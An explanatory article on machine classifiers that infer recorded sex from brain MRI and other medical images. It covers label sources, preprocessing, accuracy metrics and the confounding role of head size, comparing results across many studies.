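# Machine inference of sex from medical images

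## How a classifier reads sex from a scan, and how its accuracy is measured

Machine inference of sex from medical images means using a computer program to tell, from a scan or X-ray alone, whether it came from a man or a woman. Such a program, called a classifier, takes an image and returns the probability that it belongs to one of two classes. Researchers have built classifiers for MRI scans of the brain and for X-rays of the chest, hand and wrist, and some are much more accurate than a trained person. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (Ebel, Domin and colleagues, 2023) compared a fairly simple classifier with an experienced neurologist, who was one of the paper's authors, on the same 100 brain scans. The classifier got 94 right and the neurologist got 62, even though the neurologist had the easier version of the task. He worked from the original scans, while the classifier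 worked from processed ones that had lost the shape of the head and much of the information about its size.

Hospitals nearly always know a patient's sex already, so researchers usually have other reasons for inferring it from images. Forensic examiners do need the answer, because they may have only bones, and knowing the sex narrows the search for a name. Neuroscientists use the task to study sex differences. If a program can separate the two groups, the images must differ, and the researchers can then look for how. People who develop methods use sex as a benchmark because most datasets record it and, as Ebel and colleagues point out, it supplies far more examples of each class than most diseases do. Auditors of diagnostic software worry that a network that can infer sex might use it when diagnosing disease, and might then make more mistakes for one sex than the other.

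### What the images record

An MRI scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and measures the signals that come back. Different pulse timings produce different kinds of image. In a T1-weighted scan, which shows anatomy, gray matter (mostly nerve cell bodies), white matter (the fibres that connect them) and fluid appear in different shades, so software can measure the volume, thickness and folding of each part of the brain. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each holding one number.

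Diffusion MRI measures the movement of water, which moves more easily along a bundle of white matter fibres than across it. The scan therefore gives information about the direction and fine structure of the fibres. A common summary measure is fractional anisotropy, which ranges from 0, where water moves equally in every direction, to 1, where it moves along a single line.

Functional MRI tracks brain activity over time by measuring the changes in blood oxygen that accompany it. The person performs a task or lies at rest during the scan. Classifiers are often given the brain's functional connectivity, a table of how closely the signals from each pair of regions rise and fall together.

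An X-ray image records how much of the beam passes through the body to the detector. Bone absorbs more of the beam than soft tissue does, and air absorbs hardly any. Everything between the source and the detector is overlaid in one flat picture.

### What the label records

Sex is distinct from gender identity, which is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or another gender. Ackley, Zimmerman and Flatt (2023), in *Discordance in chromosomal and self-reported sex in the UK Biobank*, treat sex as a set of bodily traits: reproductive anatomy, chromosomes, hormone levels and secondary characteristics. A classifier is trained to predict one entry in a database, usually with two possible values, rather than sex or gender identity directly. The source of that entry varies.

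Ebel's team took its sex labels from the local residents' registration office, which records the sex assigned at birth after an external examination. The team cautions that this may not always match gender identity. UK Biobank, a British health study of about half a million adults, copied each participant's sex from the National Health Service registry at recruitment and changed the entry if the participant said it was wrong, so its sex field mixes official records with self-report. A separate field holds genetic sex.

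The mixture has little effect on accuracy figures because few people's recorded sex disagrees with their chromosomes. Among roughly 487,600 participants, Ackley and colleagues found about 200 such mismatches, or 4 in 10,000. They found a likely reason for 71% of them, either an intersex trait or a sign of transgender identity such as a diagnosis or hormone use, so most are probably not typing errors. However, a dataset with a single field cannot show how a classifier performs on transgender people. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to call such labels a "reference standard" rather than the usual "ground truth", because a medical label may itself be uncertain.

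### From scan to label

Ebel's team worked with 3,298 T1-weighted scans from the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP), which covers adults aged 21 to 90 in north-east Germany. Their software isolated the gray matter, then stretched and squeezed each brain to fit a common template, so that each voxel position refers to the same anatomical spot in everyone. It adjusted each voxel's value for how much the tissue there had expanded or shrunk, then rescaled each image to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each processed scan was a grid of 113 × 137 × 113 voxels, or about 1.75 million numbers.

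Logistic regression, the simpler of the two classifiers in the study, gives every voxel one weight. It multiplies each voxel value x by its weight w, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A positive weight means that more gray matter at that spot pushes the answer towards "female", and a negative weight pushes it towards "male". If the sum for one scan is z = 5, then p is 0.993, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the scan is labeled "female". A scan with z = −5 gets a p of 0.007 and the label "male". A scan with z = 0.2 is also labeled "female", although its p of 0.55 is barely above the cutoff. A p of 0.993 does not measure how female a brain is, and it may not be a sound estimate of the chance that the label is right. Varoquaux and Colliot (2023) warn in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic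 Value* that classifiers can be over- or under-confident, and that researchers have to check this separately by testing whether, for example, 90% of the scans with a p of 0.9 come from women.

The weights come from training on labelled scans. For each scan the program computes p and then a loss, a penalty for being wrong, which is −log p if the scan came from a woman and −log(1 − p) if it came from a man. For a woman's scan, the loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a step called gradient descent. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, write it as w := w − α · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and α sets the size of the step. For logistic regression the derivative is (p − y)x, with y equal to 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If p is too low for a woman's scan, the step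 raises the weights of the voxels where that scan has high values and lowers the weights where it has low ones. Ebel's team made 30 passes through the training scans. Because the model had hundreds of times more weights than there were scans, it could in principle have memorised them, so the team added a penalty on large weights.

A convolutional network detects local patterns anywhere in an image using filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across it. At each position, the program multiplies each weight by the voxel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern appears. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide beforehand which patterns matter. Ebel's network first shrank the scan by keeping only the largest value in each 6 × 6 × 6 block. It then applied 32 filters of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels, shrank the resulting maps again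 and combined them into 128 features. The last step is again a logistic regression, applied to those 128 features instead of the voxels.

The simpler method classified 95.8% of scans correctly, against 91.4% for the network. Ebel guesses that the network's sliding filter helped little because the template had already put every part of the brain in a standard position. Such a filter helps when a pattern may appear anywhere in the image. Ebel's explanation is more convincing than the one in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?* (Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies of sex classification from brain MRI, which attributes the difference to the rescaling of the voxel values. Rescaling cannot be the reason, because both classifiers received the same rescaled images.

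### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. Guessing yields 50% when there are equal numbers of men and women, but a useless classifier can have high accuracy when the numbers are unequal. In an example from Varoquaux and Colliot, 10 of 1,000 people have cancer, so a program that always answers "no cancer" is 99% accurate. The table shows a milder case, comparing a program that calls every scan male with one that labels 80% of each sex correctly.

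| Program and test set | Men's scans right | Women's scans right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male"; 900 men, 100 women | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% right; 900 men, 100 women | 720 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0.35 |
| 80% right; 500 men, 500 women | 400 | 400 | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of men and the percentage of women that a program classifies correctly. A program that always answers "male" has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

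Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two observers who label scans by tossing fair coins will agree half the time, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* points out. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement between the program's labels and the recorded ones, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the program assigned its labels at random while keeping the number of each the same. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It also depends on who is in the test set, and the same program scores 0.35 in one of the table's last two rows and 0.60 in the other. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) therefore marks kappa and plain accuracy as risky for comparing one dataset with another, but not balanced accuracy or the AUC.

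The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's scan gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scans and the AUC stay the same, but accuracy may fall sharply because many men now score above the cutoff. A high AUC with poor accuracy therefore often indicates a misplaced cutoff, which is easy to fix with some labelled scans from the new scanner.

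Cohen's d is the difference between men's and women's means on a single measurement, such as the volume of one brain region, divided by the groups' common standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d determines how accurately that measurement can classify people by sex. With a d of 0.2, the best possible accuracy is 54% and the AUC is 0.56. With a d of 1, these rise to 69% and 0.76, and with a d of 2, to 84% and 0.92.

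A classifier can still do well when no single brain region sets men apart from women, because it can combine many weak measurements. If k measurements are independent and each has the same d, their best weighted sum has an effect size of d√k. A hundred such measurements with a d of 0.2, each nearly useless alone, would together reach a d of 2. Brain regions are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

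### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar data

A classifier may have memorised the scans it trained on, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it reads new ones. An internal test uses scans that the researchers held back from the same dataset. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every scan has been used for testing. Ebel's team split the SHIP scans into five parts, held one back for testing and trained on the rest, then repeated this for each of the other parts. In each round, they split the remaining scans into five again so that they could decide when to stop adjusting the model without using the test scans. The published accuracy is the average across the 25 resulting models.

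Held-back scans must be separate from the scans used for training. If one person has a scan in each set, the program may recognise the person. Using the whole dataset to choose the most informative brain measurements before splitting it also leaks information about the held-back scans into training. Reinke and colleagues list a small test set as a hazard for all their measures for classifying whole images, including accuracy and the AUC. For example, the 94 correct answers out of 100 in the contest with the neurologist are compatible with a true accuracy from about 88% to 97%.

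An external test runs a classifier on a different dataset without retraining it. Ebel's team tested the SHIP classifier on 399 young American adults from the Human Connectome Project, after removing twins and siblings. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.9%, and the AUC from 0.994 to 0.983. Differences in age, scanner and processing can contribute to such a drop. Sapuan and colleagues found that only a minority of the studies reporting high accuracy had run an external test or corrected explicitly for head size. Readers can't tell from the word "validation" whether a study ran an external test, because it can also mean an internal test or the tuning of a model during training. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word for this reason.

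### Confounders

A confounder is a variable linked to both the image and the label, which lets a classifier succeed without the feature that the researcher wants to study. Suppose a teacher trains a classifier on photographs of pupils' work to find out whether left-handed and right-handed pupils write differently. If the left-handers happened to sit at the table with the blue pens, the classifier can get every page right from the ink colour, and the teacher learns nothing about handwriting. An internal test will not expose the confounder, because the held-back pages have the same blue ink, but an external test on pages from another school will if that school hands out its pens differently.

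In brain scans the main confounder is overall size, since men's brains are larger on average. An external test doesn't protect against this, because men also have larger brains at other hospitals. This is not a problem for an examiner with unidentified remains, who can use any clue, but it is a serious one for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether male and female brains differ in anything besides size. Other confounders are harder to spot. Ebel and colleagues note that in the SHIP data, cardiorespiratory fitness is correlated with sex and also, within each sex, with the volume of gray matter in some regions. A classifier could therefore be picking up differences in how people live, and its accuracy would look the same.

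## Sex from structural and diffusion MRI of the brain

What a classifier can learn from a brain scan depends on how software processed it beforehand. The raw image contains the scalp, skull, eyes and neck as well as the brain. The head may be tilted, and one side may be brighter than the other for technical reasons. Some researchers remove nearly all of this before training, along with much of the variation in brain shape, while others leave the scan almost unchanged.

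### Preparing the scan

Ebel and colleagues prepared the scans in a typical way. Their software filtered out noise, evened out the brightness, roughly aligned the head with a standard position, and then removed everything except the brain, a step called skull stripping. Without skull stripping, a classifier might rely on the face or the skull, and its accuracy would be weak evidence about the brain.

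The next step was tissue segmentation, in which the software estimated what fraction of each voxel was gray matter, white matter or fluid. A voxel on the edge of the cortex might be 0.6 gray and 0.4 white. The team kept only the map of gray matter fractions and warped it to fit the template.

A warp of this kind gives every brain the same size and nearly the same shape, so it erases most differences in volume. A further step, modulation, puts them back. The software multiplies each gray matter fraction g by a factor J:

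m = g × J

J is the tissue's volume in the person's head divided by its volume in the template. Suppose a patch of cortex measured 800 mm³ and the warp stretched it to 1,000 mm³. J is then 0.8, so a voxel of pure gray matter gets a value of 0.8 instead of 1, and the values across the patch still add up to 800 mm³. In Ebel's data, the sum over the whole brain matched each person's gray matter volume to within about 1 cm³. Modulation therefore preserves the amount of tissue at each place, but not the individual pattern of folds.

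Brain size also affects the data. Before Ebel's final rescaling, the voxel total had a correlation of 0.71 with intracranial volume. The rescaling removed that correlation, but the team warns that some information about size may remain, because many regions don't grow in proportion to the head.

Less flexible alignments keep more of the original anatomy. A rigid alignment only turns and shifts the brain, so its size stays the same. An affine alignment also stretches or shears the whole brain, which can equalise size but leaves most differences in shape. In *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used an affine alignment on children's scans, after which boys and girls no longer differed significantly in head size.

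### Anatomical scans

One network was trained on 1,688 T1-weighted scans from four public datasets. Its developers did little more to the scans than remove the skull, align the brain rigidly and rescale the brightness. They did not correct for brain size because they thought that doing so might distort small structures or force them to discard data. On 211 held-out scans from the same datasets, the network was 87% accurate (88% for women and 86% for men).

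The network's errors depended on brain size. When the developers divided the test scans into thirds by intracranial volume, accuracy was 85–89% in every third. But in the third with the smallest heads, 60 of the correct answers were for women. An accuracy of 89% on 70 scans means 62 correct answers, so at most two were for men. The pattern was reversed among the largest heads. In the middle third, where size is a poor clue to sex, the network made errors at a similar rate for both sexes.

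*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, trained the same basic network design on 34,918 UK Biobank scans from three imaging centres and tested it on 12,472 scans from a fourth. The AUC was 0.9997, so the network ranked a random woman and a random man in the wrong order about 3 times in 10,000. If the scores for the two sexes follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would give an accuracy of about 99%. But the fourth centre was an easy test, because UK Biobank uses the same scanner model and scanning protocol throughout. On three datasets from outside UK Biobank, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

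The larger training set probably explains part of the difference between these two results. Ebel's team found that the accuracy of both its classifiers was still rising when the training set passed 3,000 people. But the UK Biobank scans were also more uniform and came only from people aged 40 to 71, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

Classifiers also do well on children. Bi, Abrol and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Gender from Longitudinal MRI data via Deep Learning*, used gray matter maps of about 11,700 children aged 9 and 10 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States. (Many papers in this field use "gender" to mean recorded sex.) A 3D network with five convolutional layers reached a balanced accuracy of 97.3%. The team describes no correction for brain size.

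Bi's team also tested the network on scans taken two years later of 2,928 of these children. Accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher, and the team concludes that sex becomes easier to predict with age. This is weak evidence because the network must have trained on the earlier scans of many of the same children, about four in five if the split was random, and may have learned features of their individual brains.

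A separate network, trained only on how each child's gray matter had changed over the two years, reached 71%. The two sexes' brains therefore seem to develop somewhat differently at this age, but puberty complicates the interpretation because girls tend to start it earlier. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (2020) shows the effect of puberty in 674 people aged 12 to 21, where the girls were further through it than the boys. A network classified the sex of 90.3% of them correctly, but only 87.3% in a subset of 200 boys and 200 girls balanced for pubertal stage.

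### Diffusion scans

Diffusion MRI provides information other than the amount of tissue. In *Brain Differences Between Men and Women*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used scans of 1,065 adults aged 22 to 36 from the Human Connectome Project. They computed maps of fractional anisotropy, the degree to which water diffuses mainly in one direction, and shrank them to 58 × 70 × 58 voxels to fit in their computer's memory. A 3D neural network with three convolutional layers classified sex correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a support vector machine, an older method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes.

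Xin's team describes no correction for brain size. Chen, Bayanagari and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with diffusion MRI as in vivo microscope reveals sex-related differences*, tried to remove it by aligning the maps of 1,031 people from the same project with a standard template. They compared three designs:

- A 2D network processed the brain three slices at a time and then combined the results.
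- A 3D network processed the whole volume at once.
- A vision transformer cut the volume into small blocks and learned how distant blocks relate to one another.

The 2D network did best on fractional anisotropy, with an accuracy of 91% and an AUC of 0.98. The test set had only 100 people, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%, and the result is not clearly worse than Xin's 93.3%.

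Two other groups used anatomical scans from the same project. In *Interpretation of 3D CNNs for Brain MRI Data Classification*, Kan, Aliev and colleagues (2020) rebuilt Xin's network for T1-weighted images and also trained simpler classifiers on 935 ready-made measurements, such as regional volumes and surface areas. In *Representative scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images*, Toews, Vázquez Romaguera and colleagues (2025) broke each scan into small distinctive patches, rescaled the patches to a common size and matched them between people. The table compares the four groups' results.

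| Study | Input | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Fractional anisotropy | 3D network | 93.3% |
| Xin and colleagues | Fractional anisotropy | Support vector machine | 78.2% |
| Xin and colleagues | Mean diffusivity | 3D network | 65.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Fractional anisotropy | 2D network | 91% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mean diffusivity | 2D network | 90% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mean diffusivity | 3D network | 86% |
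| Kan and colleagues | T1-weighted scan | 3D network | 92% |
| Kan and colleagues | T1-weighted scan | Support vector machine | 90% |
| Kan and colleagues | 935 anatomical measurements | Logistic regression | 92% |
| Toews and colleagues | Size-normalised patches of T1-weighted scans | Patch matching | 91.9% |

Mean diffusivity is the average speed of water movement in all directions. Xin's network reached only 65.8% accuracy with it, and the team concluded that fractional anisotropy is better at revealing sex differences. Chen's results contradict this. Mean diffusivity did about as well as fractional anisotropy in largely the same people, so the information was in the scans and Xin's network failed to extract it. Training also affected accuracy. Chen's transformer scored only 69% on fractional anisotropy when trained from scratch, but 83% when the team first trained it to fill in missing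 blocks of scans without any sex labels. Low accuracy may therefore be due more to the program's limitations than to a lack of sex differences in the brain.

The advantage of deep networks is also smaller than Xin's comparison suggests. It was 15 percentage points in that comparison but only 2 in Kan's, and logistic regression on ready-made measurements did as well as Kan's network. Alignment may partly explain the difference. A support vector machine compares scans position by position, so it is less accurate if the same position falls in different tissue in different people, and Xin's team does not mention warping the maps to a template. Kan's network was also at a disadvantage because its scans had been shrunk to about one voxel for every 89 in the original.

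Family resemblance may also have inflated some of these results. The Human Connectome Project recruited many twins and siblings. If one identical twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier can benefit from their resemblance because they have the same sex. Ebel's team removed relatives and Toews's group used 422 unrelated people, but Xin, Chen and Kan describe no such precaution. Since Toews's group still reached 91.9%, family resemblance is unlikely to account for most of the accuracy.

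### Why the figures cannot be ranked

In the review by Sapuan and colleagues, accuracies for T1-weighted images range from 56.0% to 98.06%. Hu, Luo and Zhao (2019) achieved the highest accuracy, using an unusual type of network on young adults. The review's abstract gives a maximum of 96.0% for diffusion MRI, but that classifier also used T1- and T2-weighted scans and reached only 83% with diffusion data alone. The highest accuracy for diffusion data alone is Xin's 93.3%.

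The abstract also seems to misdate the literature search, giving January 2024 where the methods section gives 19 January 2026. The later date is more plausible because the review includes Chen's paper, which came out in May 2024. Still, none of the review's 35 studies dates from 2025, so it is not a reliable guide to recent work. The review also includes the network trained on four datasets, although a fifth of the scans came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the review's rules allow only 3 tesla.

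Sapuan's team rated the risk of bias across the studies as moderate to high because few studies corrected for volume or used external tests. It also looked for leaks between training and test data, such as choosing brain regions using the whole dataset. *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (2026) describes a check for this kind of leak, in which the researchers chose the regions from 1,164 UK Biobank scans and then used them to classify people in the Human Connectome Project.

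The review compares age groups less carefully, using the best score from a single study for each. It suggests that sex differences in the brain may peak in early adulthood, because the best score was 98.06% for young adults, 97.3% for children and 95.78% for samples covering most of adult life. But the studies also differed in their programs and sample sizes, and the 95.78% came from logistic regression on the modulated maps described above. To measure the effect of age, researchers would have to run the same classifier, with the same processing, on equally large groups of different ages.

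The ABCD study shows how much the choice of input and method matters even when the children come from the same cohort:

- Bi's team reached 97.3% with whole maps of gray matter.
- Adeli's team, which had equalised head size, reached 89.6%, according to Bi.
- Brennan and colleagues (2021) reached 86.3% with a support vector machine that combined the area, thickness, volume and brightness of cortical regions, according to Sapuan's review.
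- Metoki, Chauvin and colleagues (2024), in *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy, captures the interrelationship*, trained a support vector machine on 3,129 of the children, and the review gives its accuracy as 76% for cortical thickness alone.

These studies used different inputs and sample sizes, so Bi's top result doesn't show that its network is better. Cortical thickness leaves out most of what a full map contains, including the size of each region, and Adeli's team deliberately gave up a useful clue. Mendes, Pinaya and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Gender and Age from Brain Structural MRI of Children and Adolescents*, trained 3D networks on two much smaller collections of young people's scans and got AUCs of only 0.82 and 0.85.

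Network design can also matter. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (2023) compares three designs on scans from a large Alzheimer's study. The designs were 91%, 92% and 97% accurate on images from Siemens scanners in one phase of that study.

### Heat maps and region tests

The most direct way to test which parts of the brain a classifier relies on is to give it one part at a time. Xin's team trained a separate network on each of 246 gray matter and 48 white matter regions, and every network was more than 75% accurate. The best, at 89.7%, used the middle cerebellar peduncle, a thick bundle of fibres that leads into the cerebellum. A standard statistical comparison of the white matter tracts had found no significant difference between the sexes in the same data.

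Xin's team concludes that sex differences exist throughout the brain. That may be right, but a single clue present everywhere, such as overall size, could produce the same result. Size could also explain the team's finding that men's brains are more "complex." That finding rests on entropy, which measures how evenly an image's voxels are spread over the possible brightness values. A larger brain fills more of the frame and leaves less of the uniform background, which alone could raise the entropy.

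Toews's group normalised the size of its patches, so they are better evidence for widespread differences. Most patches were weakly informative, and different sets of them appeared in different people. One pair, in the left and right thalamus, appeared in 97% of people and predicted sex with 74% accuracy.

Another test, occlusion, hides one region at a time from a trained network and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Bi's team found the largest effects in the frontal lobe and the lower temporal lobe. Chen's team applied the test to 48 white matter regions, and the number that mattered depended heavily on the network. For mean diffusivity, it was 25 with the 2D network, 13 with the transformer and 2 with the 3D network, although all three had AUCs of 0.95 or more. If networks can classify the same people about equally well from different regions, a region that one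 network doesn't rely on may still differ between the sexes.

Some of the listed regions may also be false positives. Chen's team counted any region with a p-value below 0.05. With 48 tests, about two regions would pass by chance even if none mattered, and the 3D network had only two or three for each type of map. Chance doesn't fully explain the results, though, because that network's regions were consistently large central structures such as the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

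Heat maps give a score to every voxel instead of every region. Many of them show the gradient, which is how much the output would change if that voxel became slightly brighter. Kan's team compared three methods:

- Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back to each voxel.
- Grad-CAM works from the last set of feature maps inside the network, so its heat map is coarser.
- Meaningful perturbation searches for the smallest area that the researchers can blur to change the answer.

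The first two methods were very sensitive to tiny changes in the network's weights. Kan's team recommends fixing the random numbers used in training, which makes a heat map repeatable but does not make it correct. The team also used the third method to select the most important areas for each sex, then tested the network on those areas alone. Accuracy was 59% with either sex's areas, 82% with both sets, and 92% with the whole scan. The selected areas therefore held much but not all of the useful information, although Kan's team writes that they contained everything necessary.

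A heat map also doesn't show which feature of a region matters. For the network trained on four datasets, the average maps for women and men had a correlation of 0.99. Both maps show where small changes to the image would affect the answer, but not whether a region is larger, thinner or differently shaped in either sex.

Juglan's team made heat maps for the network that inferred sex and for a second network that inferred age. Both sets highlighted similar areas, mainly the brainstem and structures deep in the brain, so the maps may reflect how such networks process scans more than they reflect sex. The maps for sex also looked similar in UK Biobank and the three outside datasets. The team suggests that the network may have found general anatomical features, but cautions that such maps need further validation. The network was also much less accurate on the outside datasets, despite the similar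 maps.

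## How much brain volume alone reveals

Heat maps cannot show whether a network relies on overall brain size, because size is not located in any one region. A better approach is to test how well size alone predicts sex. Researchers usually measure brain size as total intracranial volume (TIV), the volume inside the skull. TIV includes the fluid around the brain, so it stays roughly constant when the brain shrinks with age.

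*A meta-analysis of sex differences in human brain structure* (Ruigrok, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies from 1990 to early 2013 and found that men's total intracranial volume (TIV) is about 12% larger on average. Without correction for body size, the gap was 11% for the brain itself, 9% for gray matter and 13% for white matter. Some large datasets show a slightly bigger gap in TIV. Ebel and colleagues found means of 1,609 ml for men and 1,406 ml for women in the SHIP data, a difference of 14%, and a difference of 16% in their sample from the Human Connectome Project.

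### From a difference in means to an accuracy

How well total intracranial volume (TIV) can classify people by sex depends on both the gap between the male and female averages and how much TIV varies within each sex. Cohen's d combines the two by dividing the gap by the within-sex standard deviation. *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences* (Sanchis-Segura, Ibañez-Gual and colleagues, 2020) compared 444 men and 444 women from the Human Connectome Project. The men's mean TIV was 212.8 ml larger, with a d of 1.86, which implies a standard deviation of about 114 ml within each sex.

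Suppose that TIV follows a bell curve of the same width in each sex, that the sexes are equally common, and that a rule labels everyone above some cutoff as male. The best cutoff is halfway between the two means, where the curves cross. Moving it either way would add more errors for one sex than it would remove for the other. Each mean is then d/2 standard deviations from the cutoff, so the rule is right for the same share of men and women:

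accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUC is the probability that a random man has a larger TIV than a random woman. The difference between two such people has a mean of d standard deviations, and its own spread is √2 times that of a single person, because the variances add. Therefore:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

With a d of 1.86, the accuracy is Φ(0.93), or 82%, and the AUC is Φ(1.32), or 0.91.

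The SHIP data fit this prediction closely. Ebel's team labelled every scan with a TIV below 1,530 ml as female and every other scan as male, and 82.2% of the labels were right. The team apparently chose the cutoff using the same scans, but this would inflate the accuracy only slightly, because fitting a single cutoff to data from 3,298 people leaves little room for overfitting.

The table applies the two formulas to the same sample and to two sets of figures from UK Biobank. *Intracranial volume* (Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean and spread of TIV for 35,732 people, which give a d of about 1.7. *Remembering the null hypothesis when searching for brain sex differences* (Eliot, 2024) cites a d of 1.31 for the volume of the brain itself.

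| Sample | Measure | d | Predicted accuracy | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project | TIV | 1.86 | 82% | 0.91 |
| UK Biobank | TIV | 1.7 | 80% | 0.88 |
| UK Biobank | Brain volume | 1.31 | 74% | 0.82 |

Brain volume is probably a weaker clue to sex than total intracranial volume (TIV) because it also depends on age. In *Predicting brain volumes from anthropometric and demographic features*, another analysis of UK Biobank, sex was the main predictor of TIV, while brain volume was more sensitive to age. An old man's brain may have shrunk to the size of a younger woman's while his skull has stayed the same size.

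### What a higher accuracy adds

Ebel's team regards any accuracy up to about 82% as trivial unless the researchers have corrected for brain size. An uncorrected accuracy of 85% or 90% reflects more extra information than the difference of 3 or 8 percentage points suggests, because each further point is harder to gain.

Effect sizes give a fairer comparison. If two measurements are independent within each sex, their best combination has a d of √(d₁² + d₂²). An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a d of 2.07. If TIV contributes 1.86, the rest of the scan must contribute √(2.07² − 1.86²), or about 0.9, which alone would give 68% accuracy. For 90% accuracy, the rest must contribute about 1.76, which alone would give 81%. A classifier that makes full use of size and reaches 90% therefore gets nearly as much information from the rest of the scan as from size.

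An accuracy that hasn't been corrected for brain size does not show how much the classifier relied on size. A classifier might reach 85% by combining size with a few weak clues, or without using size at all. With a small test set, an accuracy of 85% may not even be better than that of a simple cutoff on total intracranial volume (TIV), because the plausible range for 100 scans is about 77% to 91%.

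Sanchis-Segura's team trained 12 kinds of classifier on the raw gray matter volumes of 116 brain regions, then trained the same 12 on TIV alone. Nearly all the classifiers trained on regional volumes were more than 90% accurate on the training scans, but their average accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on held-out people. The classifiers trained on TIV averaged about 84% in training and fell by only about 1 point. The regional volumes were therefore no better than TIV alone for classifying new people.

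Anatomy can still add information beyond size. This result came from a training set of only 622 people and from regional totals, which hide any pattern within a region. With more people and a full map of gray matter, Ebel's logistic regression reached 95.8% accuracy, far above what size alone could achieve. The comparison with size casts more doubt on modest results, such as the accuracies above 75% that Xin's team got from single regions. TIV alone gives about 82% among participants in the same project, so a region could exceed 75% merely because it partly reflects overall size.

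### How size survives rescaling

Ebel's team suspected that rescaling the images had not removed all information about size, and the classifiers' scores support this. In both sexes, people with larger heads tended to get more "male" scores. The correlation between total intracranial volume (TIV) and the "female" score from logistic regression was −0.35 among women and −0.31 among men. For the convolutional network, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.27.

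The team calculated these correlations within each sex, which matters because scores and TIV both differ between men and women. In the whole sample, they would be correlated even if the classifier ignored size. The correlations are moderate. A value of −0.35 means that TIV accounts for about 12% of the variation in women's scores. They do not show how much the leftover information about size improved accuracy.

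The uneven growth of the brain's regions explains how size survives. The volume V of a region roughly follows a power law:

V = α × TIV^β

The constants α and β differ between regions. *The power-proportion method for intracranial volume correction in volumetric imaging analysis* (Liu, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) bases a correction for head size on this relationship. If β is 1, the region takes up the same share of every head. *Sex differences in the human brain* (DeCasien, Guma and colleagues, 2022) notes that cerebral white matter takes up a larger share of larger brains and the amygdala a smaller share, so β is above 1 for cerebral white matter and below 1 for the amygdala.

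Suppose one head is 14% larger than another. A region with a β of 0.7 will be 9.6% larger, but its share of the head will be 3.9% smaller. A region with a β of 1.2 will be 17% larger, and its share will be 2.7% larger. Scaling an image to a standard size changes every region by the same factor, so it cannot undo these differences in proportion. A large brain shrunk to a standard size still has the proportions of a large brain, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

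Dividing each regional volume by TIV has the same weakness. In the raw data from Sanchis-Segura's team, men had the larger average volume in all 116 regions. After the division, 76 regions still differed significantly between the sexes, but women now had the larger average in 64 of them. The division also made the volume of the right crus II, a part of the cerebellum, more dependent on TIV, which explained only 2% of the variation before the division and 25% after it.

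Cortical thickness has little to do with head size, so dividing it by total intracranial volume (TIV) to correct for head size would give a classifier information about head size that the raw measurements mostly lacked. In the UK Biobank data, Brzezinski-Rittner's team found that age and sex together explained about 5% of the variation in raw thickness and 34% after division by TIV. When the team then controlled for TIV, the figure fell to about 1%.

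### Who gets misclassified

A cutoff on TIV always misclassifies women with large heads and men with small ones, so an accuracy of 82% does not mean that each person has an 82% chance of being classified correctly. More complex classifiers can have the same bias. The network trained on four datasets showed it when its developers grouped its errors by head size.

In *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias* (2023), Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues tested whether brain size biased a support vector machine's predictions of sex. They trained it on gray matter maps from 1,292 people, with men and women matched for age but not for total intracranial volume. It labelled 96.9% of 322 held-out people correctly. It misclassified only two of the 161 women, and the paper's rank statistics imply that both were among the four women with the largest heads.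 The eight men it misclassified had smaller heads on average than the other men. This pattern appeared even though software had already scaled every image for head size.

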